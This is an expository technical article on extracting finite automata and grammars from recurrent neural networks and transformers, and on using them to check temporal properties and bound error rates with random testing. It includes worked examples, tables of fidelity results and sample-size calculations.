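# Verifying and Testing Recurrent Neural Networks with Extracted Automata

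## What is an automaton extracted from a recurrent network, and why check it?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its state, after each symbol. Extracting an automaton from a trained RNN means building a finite-state machine that gives the same answers as the network, or nearly the same. The RNN's state vector may have hundreds of entries, and nobody can tell from the weights which sequences the network will accept. A finite automaton, by contrast, has a short list of states and an explicit table of transitions. Exact algorithms can use this table to determine, for instance, whether the automaton ever accepts a forbidden sequence.

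Researchers first extracted automata from recurrent networks to find out what the networks had learned. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned small trained networks into automata to recover the grammar behind the training data. Separately, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, studied how to test whether a system of unknown structure, such as a telephone switch or communication protocol, satisfies a given property. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied an automata-learning algorithm to the kinds of RNN that practitioners were using. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, combined that learning with property checks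 in the style of black-box checking. More recently, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite alphabets, and *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses extracted automata to study networks trained on a parity task.

### The network as a classifier of words

Fix a finite alphabet Σ, say {0, 1}. A word is a finite sequence of symbols from Σ, and Σ* is the set of all words, including the empty one. An RNN classifier R has an initial state vector h₀, an update function g and a decision function f. To classify a word x₁x₂…xₙ, the network computes

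hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) for t = 1, …, n,

and then applies f to the last vector hₙ. The value of f is "accept" or "reject"; usually the network computes a number between 0 and 1 and accepts if it exceeds 0.5. The language of the network, L(R), is the set of words it accepts.

Three architectures are common in the literature, and they differ only in g. The Elman network is the simplest. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM) add gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. Whatever its architecture, an RNN classifier is already a deterministic state machine, as Weiss and colleagues point out, but it may have infinitely many states.

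### A finite automaton with three states

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including a start state and a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a word if the word's transitions lead from the start state to an accepting state. DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages.

Take the language (10)*, which contains the empty word, 10, 1010, 101010 and so on. It belongs to the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over {0, 1} that researchers have long used as benchmarks for extraction. Three states are enough:

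| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (start) | C | B | yes |
| B | A | C | no |
| C | C | C | no |

On the word 1010 the machine goes through B, A, B and back to A, and accepts. On 100 it goes through B and A to C. The first wrong symbol always leads to C, a trap state that the machine can't leave, so it rejects the word whatever symbols follow.

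### Two ways to extract an automaton

The older way to extract an automaton is to run the network on words, record its internal state vectors, group vectors that lie close together, and treat each group as one state of the automaton. The hope is that a well-trained network keeps its vectors in separate clusters, one for each state of the machine it has learned.

Omlin and Giles grouped the state vectors with a grid. They cut the range of each of the N state neurons into q equal intervals, which divides the state space into q^N cells. Starting from the cell that contains h₀, their algorithm feeds each symbol to the network, finds the cell where the new vector lands, and adds a transition to it. The first vector to reach a cell represents the whole cell. In their worked example, a network with two state neurons and q = 3 has nine cells, of which the search reaches six. A standard minimisation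 algorithm then merges the states that behave alike, and the resulting automaton accepts exactly the words without three consecutive 0s.

The extracted automaton depends on the grid. One trained network yielded three different minimised automata, with q = 3, 6 and 8. All three classified every training word correctly, but only the smallest was the automaton that had generated the data. Grids also scale badly. Weiss and colleagues tried two intervals per dimension on their own networks, which gave even the smallest network a grid of 2⁵⁰ cells, and extraction did not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds.

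Later work mostly replaces the grid with a clustering algorithm. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used k-means, which sorts the recorded vectors into a preset number K of clusters. They kept the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol, then minimised the resulting automaton. If K is too small, vectors that behave differently share a cluster, and the same symbol then seems to lead from that cluster to two different clusters, even though the network is deterministic.

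The second way treats the network as a closed box. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm of 1987 learns a DFA from two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a given word belongs to the language; for a network, this means running it on the word. An equivalence query asks whether the current hypothesis H, a complete DFA, accepts exactly the right words, and if it does not, the answer comes with a counterexample, a word on which the two differ. (Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied these together with several other query types.)

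Suppose a network accepts exactly (10)*. L* first runs it on the empty word, which it accepts, and on 0 and 1, which it rejects. So far 0 and 1 look alike. After two more queries, on 00 and 01, L* has a consistent two-state hypothesis that accepts only the empty word. The equivalence query returns a counterexample, say 10. L* takes its suffix 0 as a new test to append to words. The network accepts 10 but rejects 00, so the words 1 and 0 must lead to different states. L* adds a third state and makes a few more membership queries. Its hypothesis then matches the table above, and the next equivalence query succeeds.

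If the target language is regular and all the answers L* receives are correct, L* is guaranteed to find the unique smallest DFA for that language, in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the DFA and the length of the longest counterexample. With a neural network, the language may not be regular and the answers may be wrong.

### Why the result is usually approximate

An RNN can accept a language that no DFA accepts. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the words made of n a's followed by n b's. A machine with k states cannot distinguish more than k counts, so no finite number of states is enough. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained a ten-dimensional LSTM on this language with n up to 100. The network learned to use part of its state vector as a counter that goes up on each a and down on each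 b, and it generalised well up to n = 256. Beyond that, small errors in the count add up, and over a range of n the network rejects aⁿbⁿ and accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹.

Weiss and colleagues argue that some architectures cannot count without limit when their numbers have finite precision. These include GRUs and Elman networks whose activation function keeps values within a bounded range. The languages these networks recognize are regular, so an exact DFA exists for each network. That DFA may be too large to write down, because a state vector of fifty 32-bit numbers has up to 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible values.

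The equivalence query is the other obstacle, because no finite set of runs can show that a network and an automaton agree on infinitely many words. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide equivalence for pairs of idealised RNNs that assign a weight to each word. The proof builds an RNN that simulates a Turing machine and differs from a trivial RNN exactly if the machine halts, so an algorithm for equivalence would also solve the halting problem. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to comparing a probabilistic automaton with an RNN that uses ReLU activations. Both theorems assume weighted networks with unlimited precision, so they do not cover accept/reject classifiers running on real hardware, for which Weiss and colleagues say only that the problem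 is likely to be intractable.

In practice, a weaker check replaces the equivalence query. The simplest is to try random words and look for one on which the network and the L* hypothesis disagree. Weiss and colleagues instead build a second automaton by partitioning the network's state space, and compare it with the hypothesis. When the two automata disagree on a word, running the network on that word shows which is wrong, and the method corrects that one. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but the two automata can agree with each other and still both differ from the network.

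### Fidelity

Fidelity is how often the automaton and the network give the same answer on a chosen set or distribution of words, and it can vary greatly with that choice. Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs on random ten-state languages over three letters and extracted automata that agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of sampled words, on average, at lengths from 10 to 1,000. Extraction was harder for their balanced-parentheses networks, where every hypothesis automaton was correct only up to some nesting depth and each counterexample raised that depth by one. With random sampling as the equivalence test, the automaton for the GRU reached only depth 2, yet it still agreed with the network on 87.12% of the training words. Even an automaton that rejects everything could score well on uniformly random strings, because hardly any of them are balanced.

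Fidelity is also different from accuracy on the task. Omlin and Giles trained networks on 1,000 example words and tested them on random words of length 1,000. The networks misclassified 4.59% on average, while the smallest automata consistent with the training data misclassified 0.02%. These automata are useful for recovering the grammar but poorly suited to checking the network, because they omit nearly all of its mistakes on long words.

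### What the automaton is for

One use is to check a property. The user writes the property as a second automaton, the specification A, which accepts exactly the words that the network is allowed to accept. The check is whether the network's language is contained in the specification's, L(R) ⊆ L(A). Khmelnitsky and colleagues ask for inclusion rather than equality because the network's language will rarely be regular. In their example, a network should recognise valid XML documents. Correct nesting of tags is not regular, but the weaker rule that a closing tag must follow every opening tag at some later point is, and a network that accepts a document breaking this rule is definitely wrong. For words that the network *must* accept, the same check works with the network's answers inverted.

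Extraction can also find misclassified inputs without a written specification, because every disagreement between hypothesis and network is a concrete word that a person can check. Weiss and colleagues applied it to an LSTM that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test samples. Extraction soon produced the string "25.net", which the network accepted even though it has no @ sign.

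The remaining use is to measure how thoroughly a test set exercises a network. The finite model for this is often an abstract state model, a looser transition graph built from recorded state vectors. Coverage is the share of the model's states or transitions that the tests visit, much like the share of a program's lines that its tests execute.

### What carries over to the network

Suppose a model checker (a program that searches all behaviours of a finite machine) checks H in place of the network R and finds a word that H accepts and A forbids. Running R once on that word shows whether the violation is real. If R also accepts the word, the violation is real, even if H approximates R poorly. If R rejects it, the counterexample is spurious because H is wrong about the word, and L* can use the word to improve H.

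No such test exists when the checker finds no violation. That result means L(H) ⊆ L(A), which leaves open whether the words that R accepts and H rejects satisfy the specification. For example, suppose the specification for the counting LSTM is that every accepted word has even length, which a two-state DFA can express. Every word aⁿbⁿ satisfies it, so an automaton that accepts only aⁿbⁿ for n from 1 to 100 passes the check. The network, however, violates the specification, because somewhere beyond n = 256 it accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹, which has odd length. Even an exact analysis of the automaton could not find this error, because the automaton rejects that word.

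If H is an over-approximation, meaning it accepts every word the network R accepts and possibly more, then compliance of H does imply compliance of R. Neither L* nor clustering recorded vectors guarantees an over-approximation. Random testing can bound the probability of a missed violation under a chosen distribution of words (a probably approximately correct, or PAC, guarantee), but cannot rule one out.

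Peled and colleagues found the same asymmetry in ordinary systems. Any error the tester reproduces on the system is real. If time runs out before the tester finds one, either the system is correct, or both the system and its smallest counterexample are larger than some bound that grows with the time spent. The tester can be certain if they know an upper limit n on the number of states, but this can take an enormous number of steps. Their worst case is a machine like a combination lock, which reaches its bad state only after one particular sequence of n − 1 symbols and returns to the start after a wrong one. With p symbols in the alphabet, a tester needs on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ steps to rule out such a lock, which is more than 500 million for two symbols and thirty states. For a trained RNN, the only known upper limit on the number of states may be a number like 2¹⁶⁰⁰.

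## How is a temporal property checked on an extracted automaton?

Once L* or clustering has produced an automaton H, a program can check properties of H exactly. A temporal property is a rule about the order of events in a word, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The program turns the rule into a second automaton A, runs H and A side by side, and looks for a word that H accepts and A rejects. If it finds one, the user runs the network R on that word.

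For example, a network might read logs of operations on a file, where the symbols are o (open), c (close) and r (read). It should accept a log only if every read happens while the file is open. A single close closes the file, no matter how many opens came before it.

### Turning the rule into an automaton

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to later positions in a sequence. The file rule needs two of them. G φ ("always φ") holds if φ is true at every position from the current one to the end of the word. φ W ψ ("φ until ψ", in its weak form) holds if φ is true at every position before the first ψ; if ψ never occurs, φ must stay true to the end. "Read only while open" then becomes

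(¬r W o) ∧ G(c → (¬r W o)).

The left half forbids reads before the first open. The right half forbids reads between a close and the next open.

LTL formulas over finite words compile into DFAs, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues note, and so do regular expressions. One standard construction uses formulas as states. Each state records what the rest of the word must still satisfy, and each symbol rewrites that formula. Write ψ for ¬r W o and χ for G(c → ψ), so that the start state is ψ ∧ χ. Reading o there satisfies ψ, and only χ remains. Reading c leaves both ψ and χ in force. Reading r makes ψ false, and nothing later in the word can repair that. In the state χ, the symbols o and r change nothing, while c brings ψ back. No further formulas arise, so A has three states:

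| State of A | Formula | On o | On c | On r | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| closed (start) | ψ ∧ χ | open | closed | bad | yes |
| open | χ | open | closed | open | yes |
| bad | false | bad | bad | bad | no |

A state is accepting if its formula holds when no symbols are left. The formulas for "closed" and "open" only forbid certain later reads, so they hold at the end of a word. The construction always terminates, but in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

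### Running the two automata together

Suppose the extracted automaton H counts opens, up to two. Its states 0, 1 and 2 represent the count, and all three accept. The symbol o raises the count by one (but not above 2), and c lowers it by one (but not below 0). A read leaves the count unchanged, except in state 0, where it leads to a rejecting sink X.

The program complements A by swapping its accepting and rejecting states. The result accepts exactly the forbidden words, because every word leads A to exactly one state. The program then builds the product of H and the complement, in which each state is a pair of one state from each machine and each symbol moves both components at once. A pair is a violation if its H state is accepting and its A state is "bad". L(H) ⊆ L(A) holds exactly when no violation is reachable from the start.

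| Product state | On o | On c | On r | Violation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, closed), start | (1, open) | (0, closed) | (X, bad) | no |
| (1, open) | (2, open) | (0, closed) | (1, open) | no |
| (2, open) | (2, open) | (1, closed) | (2, open) | no |
| (1, closed) | (2, open) | (0, closed) | (1, bad) | no |
| (1, bad) | (2, bad) | (0, bad) | (1, bad) | yes |
| (2, bad) | (2, bad) | (1, bad) | (2, bad) | yes |
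| (0, bad) | (1, bad) | (0, bad) | (X, bad) | yes |
| (X, bad) | (X, bad) | (X, bad) | (X, bad) | no |

Only eight of the twelve possible pairs are reachable. The pair (X, bad) is harmless because H also rejects there, for example on the word r. The violation arises from (1, closed), where H's count is still one open although the file is closed. A breadth-first search, which tries shorter words first, reaches (1, bad) from the start through (1, open), (2, open) and (1, closed). This path spells o o c r, which is therefore the shortest word that H accepts and A forbids.

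The search is fast because it follows each transition once, and the number of states in the product is at most the number in H times the number in A. Extraction is the slow part, and in this scheme it has to finish before checking begins.

### Replaying the word on the network

If R accepts o o c r, the violation is real. The network is probably matching opens with closes like brackets, when it should remember only which of the two came last. The user should also recheck the rule, because some systems do require two closes after two opens. For those systems, the network correctly accepts o o c r and the error is in A.

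If R rejects o o c r, the counterexample is spurious, and L* can use it to revise H. Suppose the new queries show that a close leads from state 2 to state 0. States 1 and 2 then behave alike, so the revised H minimizes to A, and a second check finds no violation. The network might still accept another forbidden word, such as o o o c r. Clustering has no step for revising an automaton from a counterexample, so the user would have to cluster more finely and extract again. Spurious counterexamples occur in practice, for instance with a network trained on sequences from a cruise controller.

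Some implementations skip the replay. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a plain version of extraction followed by checking, which reports any word in L(H) but outside L(A) as a counterexample without running the network on it. Their own algorithm runs the network on the word before reporting it.

### Inclusion and its two directions

Inclusion is a weak requirement because a network that rejects every log satisfies L(R) ⊆ L(A) for any A. Equivalence, L(R) = L(A), would rule out this network, but it requires an A that defines the task completely, and a user who had such an automaton could run it instead of the network.

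Khmelnitsky and colleagues instead express the absence of false positives and the absence of false negatives as separate inclusions. If N is an automaton for words that the network must reject, the network has no false positives among them when L(R) lies inside the complement of L(N). If P is an automaton for words that the network must accept, the network has no false negatives among them when L(P) ⊆ L(R). To check the second inclusion with H in place of R, the program takes the product of P with the complement of H and looks for a pair of states in which P accepts and H rejects.

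In the XML example, a closing tag must follow every opening tag at some later point, and a network that accepts a word breaking this rule has produced a false positive. For the tag `author` the formula is G(`<author>` → F `</author>`), where F ("eventually") means at the current position or a later one before the word ends. Its DFA needs two states: an accepting one in which no closing tag is due, and a rejecting one in which a closing tag is still due. With k different tags, the DFA needs a state for each set of closing tags that could be due, which makes 2ᵏ states, or 1,024 for ten tags.

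N is the complement of this automaton. It accepts `<book><author></author><author></book>`, because no `</author>` follows the second `<author>`. It rejects `<book><author><author></author></book>`, because the single `</author>` comes after both `<author>` tags. A network that accepts this second document can therefore pass the check, even though the document is invalid XML.

### Which checks a program can decide

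Inclusion of one regular language in another is decidable by the product construction. Inclusion in a regular language remains decidable if a context-free grammar replaces H as the model. Such a grammar generates words by rewriting symbols and can describe nesting of any depth. For example, the grammar with the rules S → ε and S → aSb, where ε is the empty word, generates exactly the words aⁿbⁿ.

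To check that every word of this grammar has even length, the program uses a DFA that is in state e after an even number of symbols and in state d after an odd number. For each pair of states p and q, it checks whether S generates any word that takes the DFA from p to q. The empty word takes e to e and d to d. The rule S → aSb adds one symbol before and one after a word already generated, so the new word also leads from e to e or from d to d. Repeating the rule produces no new pairs, so no word leads from e to d, and the grammar satisfies the property for every n. The same method works for any context-free grammar and any DFA because there are only finitely many combinations of a grammar symbol and two DFA states.

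When the model H is regular and the specification G is an arbitrary context-free grammar, checking L(H) ⊆ L(G) is undecidable. If H accepts all words, the check amounts to deciding whether G generates every word, which no algorithm can do for all grammars. A program can still list the words H accepts one by one and test whether G generates each of them. It will find a violation if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever.

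Many practical specifications avoid this problem. Balanced brackets and properly nested XML with a fixed set of tags are deterministic context-free languages, meaning that a machine with a stack can recognise them with at most one possible move at each step. The complement of such a language is also deterministic context-free, so a program can decide whether a regular H is contained in the original language.

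### Grammars as a richer surrogate

A DFA extracted from a network for balanced brackets is correct only up to some nesting depth, so a check on it doesn't cover deeper words. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues therefore extract visibly pushdown grammars in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). For these grammars, the user divides the alphabet into opening symbols, closing symbols and the rest, so each symbol alone determines whether the nesting gets deeper, gets shallower or stays the same. Since the grammars are context-free, a program can still check them against any DFA.

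The method turns each well-matched word into a tree. An opening symbol gets two branches, one for the contents of the bracket and one for the matching closing symbol and everything after it. With a as the opening symbol, b as the closing one and □ as an empty leaf, the word aabb becomes a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)). A finite-state machine that reads trees can recognise languages of this kind, and an L*-style algorithm for learning such machines already existed. For a membership query, the learner converts the tree back into a word and runs the network on it. For an equivalence query, it combines random sampling with a heuristic A* search through the network's internal states.

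The paper's abstract calls the results on RNNs from earlier studies good but preliminary. When asked about the work, Barbot and colleagues said they had not yet compared it with algorithms that learn visibly pushdown automata directly, which may need fewer queries on some languages. They also said that palindromes lie outside the class.

*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) examined a limitation of the tree encoding. Some trees spell words with unmatched brackets. The learner records "reject" for these without running the network, so it cannot detect when the network accepts such a word. Da Silva and Yovine replaced the search through internal states with random sampling of trees, which let them apply the method to a transformer (an architecture without a recurrent state) trained on balanced brackets. The extracted grammar had two rules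 and was exactly the grammar of balanced brackets.

They then changed the learner so that it also queried the model on unmatched words. The model accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 it was given, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. An extracted grammar can therefore satisfy the rule "all brackets match" while the model violates it thousands of times, and more queries on matched words would not have revealed this. The counts don't estimate the model's error rate, because the words tested depended on how the learning proceeded.

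It is not known whether trained RNNs fail as badly. Da Silva and Yovine also ran their learner on the 15 languages that Barbot and colleagues had used, but the target was each language itself rather than an RNN trained on it. None of the 24,228 unmatched words was accepted, as the definition of these languages guarantees.

*Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) uses a different method to get a grammar. Its algorithm takes the series of DFAs that L* produces for a bracket network and looks for a pattern in how each DFA is built from earlier ones. It then expresses the pattern as a set of rules and converts them into a context-free grammar. The paper suggests using the grammar to help the network classify, because the network's accuracy falls as nesting gets deeper and matching brackets get further apart.

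That means the grammar describes the task better than it describes the network. This is a problem for verification, because a richer surrogate can generalise in a way that leaves out the errors a check is supposed to find. For example, the grammar for aⁿbⁿ satisfies the even-length rule for every n, but the counting LSTM of Weiss and colleagues violates it.

### Checking probabilities

A DFA accepts or rejects its input, while a network trained on film reviews, for example, usually computes the probability that a review is positive. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) extract probabilistic automata, which attach a probability to each transition.

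The extraction algorithm runs the network on its training set and groups the recorded state vectors with k-means. Each input becomes a trace, which is a sequence of clusters followed by the input's label. The algorithm arranges the traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a path, and counts how many pass through each node. For example, if 80 traces begin with cluster a, and 50 of them continue with a and 30 with b, the transition probabilities are 50/80 = 0.625 and 30/80 = 0.375. The algorithm then merges nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar continuations to form the automaton's states. One cluster can yield several states if what follows it depends on what came before.

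The basic question for such an automaton is how likely it is to reach a given state eventually. Suppose a small automaton has two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and two final ones, P (positive) and N (negative). From state 1 it stays with probability 0.5, moves to 2 with 0.25 and to P with 0.25. From state 2 it stays with probability 0.4, moves to 1 with 0.2 and to N with 0.4. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of ending in P from states 1 and 2. They satisfy

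p₁ = 0.5 p₁ + 0.25 p₂ + 0.25
p₂ = 0.4 p₂ + 0.2 p₁.

The second equation gives p₂ = p₁/3, and putting this into the first gives p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2. A model checker solves the same kind of equations for larger automata. It can also check a temporal property over the cluster symbols by building the product of the automaton and the property's DFA, then computing the probability of reaching a violation.

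Dong and colleagues use the calculation to predict labels. With common words removed, one review begins "film rival live fine little". A GRU's state vectors fall into cluster 1 for the first three words and into cluster 0 for all the rest. From the state this trace reaches, the automaton ends in "positive" with probability 0.8463 and in "negative" with probability 0.1537, so it predicts "positive".

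The automaton takes the network's clusters as input, not words, so the user must run the network on a new review before the automaton can classify it. A rule about words, such as "a review containing 'dreadful' is never positive", therefore can't be translated directly into a check on this automaton. There is also no single input to replay. Testing whether 0.8463 is right for the network would require collecting many inputs whose traces reach that state and counting how many are positive.

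The experiments covered 20 networks, an LSTM and a GRU for each of ten datasets: the seven Tomita grammars, balanced parentheses, and two sets of film reviews, from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB. Every network had a state vector of 512 numbers. The algorithm started with two clusters and added one at a time until fidelity reached 99% or 400 seconds had passed. For comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the L* extraction of Weiss and colleagues with the same time limit. The table gives fidelity on the test sets, with the Tomita results averaged over the seven grammars.

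| Dataset | Probabilistic, LSTM | Probabilistic, GRU | L*, LSTM | L*, GRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomita grammars | 95.0% | 95.6% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Balanced parentheses | 86.4% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 93.5% | 92.0% | timeout | timeout |
| IMDB | 95.3% | 85.5% | timeout | timeout |

The average fidelity of the probabilistic automata over all 20 networks was 94.29%. L* did better on average on the Tomita and parentheses datasets, but on the LSTM for the fifth Tomita grammar it reached 97.6%, against 99.3% for the probabilistic automaton. L* failed on the reviews because its alphabet there is the whole vocabulary, 20,995 words for Rotten Tomatoes. The probabilistic automaton avoids this problem by using clusters as its alphabet, but it also uses much more information from the network. The last cluster in a trace comes from the vector the network uses to compute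 its answer, so agreement above 90% is less impressive than it would be for an automaton that reads only the words.

Keeping all transitions with their probabilities mattered for fidelity. Dong and colleagues also tried a method that clusters the vectors in a similar way but keeps only the most frequent transition for each symbol, and its fidelity ranged from 52% to about 65%. The automata were not always small. With ten clusters, the automaton for the Rotten Tomatoes GRU had 48 states and the one for the IMDB GRU had 1,505, too many for a person to read but easy for a model checker to handle.

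## How much does a result on the automaton say about the network?

Even if a program finds no word that the automaton H accepts and the specification A forbids, the network R may still accept forbidden words. But H must reject all of them, so a bound on how often R accepts a word that H rejects also bounds how often R violates the specification.

### The transfer inequality

Write L(R) \ L(A) for the words that R accepts and A forbids, which are the network's violations, and L(R) \ L(H) for the words that R accepts and H rejects. Let P be a probability distribution on words. If L(H) ⊆ L(A), then

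P(L(R) \ L(A)) ≤ P(L(R) \ L(H)).

To prove it, take any violation w, which R accepts and A rejects. H also rejects w, because A accepts everything that H accepts. Every violation therefore lies in L(R) \ L(H), so the probability of a violation is at most the probability of that set.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this inequality to turn a check on H into a guarantee for R. It holds for any network architecture and any extraction method, whether or not L(R) is regular. In the file-log example, the revised automaton obeyed the rule that reads happen only while the file is open, but the network might still have accepted o o o c r. H rejects that word, so if R accepted it, its probability would count towards the right-hand side.

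The bound can be very loose, because R may accept many words that H rejects, and A may allow all of them. It also covers only words that R wrongly accepts. If R must accept certain words and H accepts all of them, any that R rejects lie in L(H) \ L(R). *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) bounds both kinds of disagreement together, which is enough for either type of property.

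Mayr and colleagues also work out what follows when H fails the check. If H and R disagree with probability at most ε, then a random word has probability at most ε of being a spurious counterexample. This doesn't imply that a real counterexample exists. Their cruise-controller network classified 99.91% of 16,000 test sequences correctly. The rule they checked was that a brake action needs an earlier acceleration with no other brake in between. Five automata, extracted in runs that had hit a limit on the number of states, violated the rule, but the network rejected every counterexample from the model checker. They then drew 2 million sequences for each automaton and found no rule-violating sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted.

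For a single specification, testing R directly against A on random words gives the same statistical guarantee as going through H. Any test word that shows R violating A also shows R disagreeing with H, so a sample on which R never accepts a word that H rejects contains no violations either. H does help when there are several specifications, because one successful comparison of R with H covers every specification that H satisfies, including any written later. H can also help find violations faster, which is the main reason for checking the property during learning.

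### How many words a test needs

Nobody can compute P(L(R) \ L(H)) exactly for a trained network, so the tester draws words at random and runs both machines on them. A PAC guarantee for this test has an error parameter ε, which is the largest disagreement rate the tester will tolerate on random words, and a confidence parameter γ. If the true rate is ε or more, an unlucky sample can still let the test pass, but with probability at most γ.

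Suppose the true rate is at least ε. One random word misses the disagreement with probability at most 1 − ε, and n independent words all miss it with probability at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

This is at most γ when n ≥ ln(1/γ)/ε. For ε = γ = 0.0005, the values Khmelnitsky and colleagues used in their main experiments, the bound gives 15,202 words. The 99.95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that this particular network is good enough, which also depends on how common bad networks were to begin with.

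The pseudocode in their article has a much larger sample size, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With that many words, the observed disagreement rate lies within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − γ, whatever the true rate is. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 50.05% does take millions of words, but a test that stops at the first disagreement only has to distinguish a rate of zero from one of ε. At ε = γ = 0.0005, the Hoeffding formula gives about 16.6 million words, over a thousand times as many as that test needs.

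The preprint of the article, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, has ε and γ the wrong way round in this formula, both in the algorithm and in the proof. The journal version corrects the algorithm but leaves the proof as it was. The error makes no difference when the two parameters are equal, as they were in the experiments, but it can matter otherwise:

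| ε | γ | No disagreement, ln(1/γ)/ε | Hoeffding, ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) | Swapped, ln(2/ε)/(2γ²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 15,202 | 16,588,100 | 16,588,100 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 300 | 18,445 | 1,060 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 2,996 | 1,844,440 | 1,521 |

In the second row, the swapped formula still gives more words than the test needs, but in the third it gives only about half the number needed. A network that disagrees on 0.1% of words would then pass with probability 22%, although the tester asked for at most 5%.

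### Testing one hypothesis after another

L* usually needs more than one test, because every disagreement leads to a new hypothesis. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad hypothesis, the chance that at least one of twenty tests does so could be close to 64%, so the confidence in the final automaton would be much lower than the stated 95%.

The usual remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. The tester allows the first hypothesis a failure probability of γ/2, the next γ/4, and the i-th γ/2ⁱ. These add up to less than γ however many hypotheses there are. Putting γ/2ⁱ in place of γ in the sample size gives

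nᵢ = (ln(1/γ) + i ln 2)/ε.

At ε = γ = 0.0005, the first hypothesis needs 16,588 words and the tenth needs 29,065, since each hypothesis needs 1,386 more than the one before. Mayr and colleagues use this formula. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also use it in the implementation behind their experiments, although their pseudocode gives the Hoeffding formula. Da Silva and Yovine apply it to transformers, with random trees in place of random words. Their ε is therefore a share of trees, which can differ from the share of words because several trees may yield the same word.

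All of this assumes that the tester draws fresh words independently from a distribution chosen in advance. Words that L* has already used are unsuitable for testing, because every new hypothesis agrees with the network on them by construction. Words that the learner happens to come across are also unsuitable, such as the words with unmatched brackets in da Silva and Yovine's experiment. They point out that finding no accepted word among these would not bound how often the model accepts unmatched words. That would require a separate sampler with a fixed distribution.

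### What the bound permits

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate random words one step at a time. At each step the word ends with probability p, and otherwise it gets another letter, by default with all letters equally likely. A word a₁…aₙ then has probability

P(a₁…aₙ) = P(a₁) · … · P(aₙ) · (1 − p)ⁿ · p,

and the average length is 1/p − 1.

With p = 0.01, the average word length is 99 symbols. A word has 1,000 or more symbols with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a network could be wrong on every such word and still satisfy the bound of 0.0005. The sample of 15,202 words would contain no such words in about 52% of tests. The network could even be wrong on all words of 757 or more symbols without exceeding the bound.

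Short words can also be improbable if they have to follow a pattern. For example, the counting LSTM breaks the even-length rule on some words aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ with n above 256. With two equally likely letters and p = 0.01, the probability of drawing any such word is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Random testing would never find this error, and the statement that violations have probability below 0.0005 would still be true.

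The same calculation works for any situation the user cares about, such as logs that contain an emergency stop. Let S be the set of words in which the situation arises, and q its probability. The violations within S can't be more probable than all violations together, so

P(violation | S) = P(violation and S)/q ≤ ε/q.

If an emergency stop occurs in one log in a thousand, a bound of 0.0005 allows the network to be wrong in half of those logs. If a situation's probability q is no greater than the bound ε, the bound allows the network to be wrong every time the situation occurs.

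A user who can generate words from S directly needs far fewer of them. To show that the network errs on at most 1% of the words in a situation with q = 0.0001, a test on general words would need ε = 0.000001, which takes 7.6 million words at γ = 0.0005. Drawing only from S takes 761, but the user has to think of S beforehand.

The distribution that words are drawn from can matter a great deal for adversarial robustness. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network ε-adversarially robust around a word w if the words within a small distance of w that the network classifies differently from w have total probability below ε. For a 50-letter word over a two-letter alphabet, with up to five letters changed, the neighbourhood contains 2,369,936 of the 2⁵⁰ words of that length, so its total probability is below about two in a billion. Read literally, the definition then holds at ε = 0.01 for every network,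 including one that changes its answer on all the neighbours. For the purely statistical tests in their experiments, they drew words from the neighbourhood itself, which gives ε a useful meaning.

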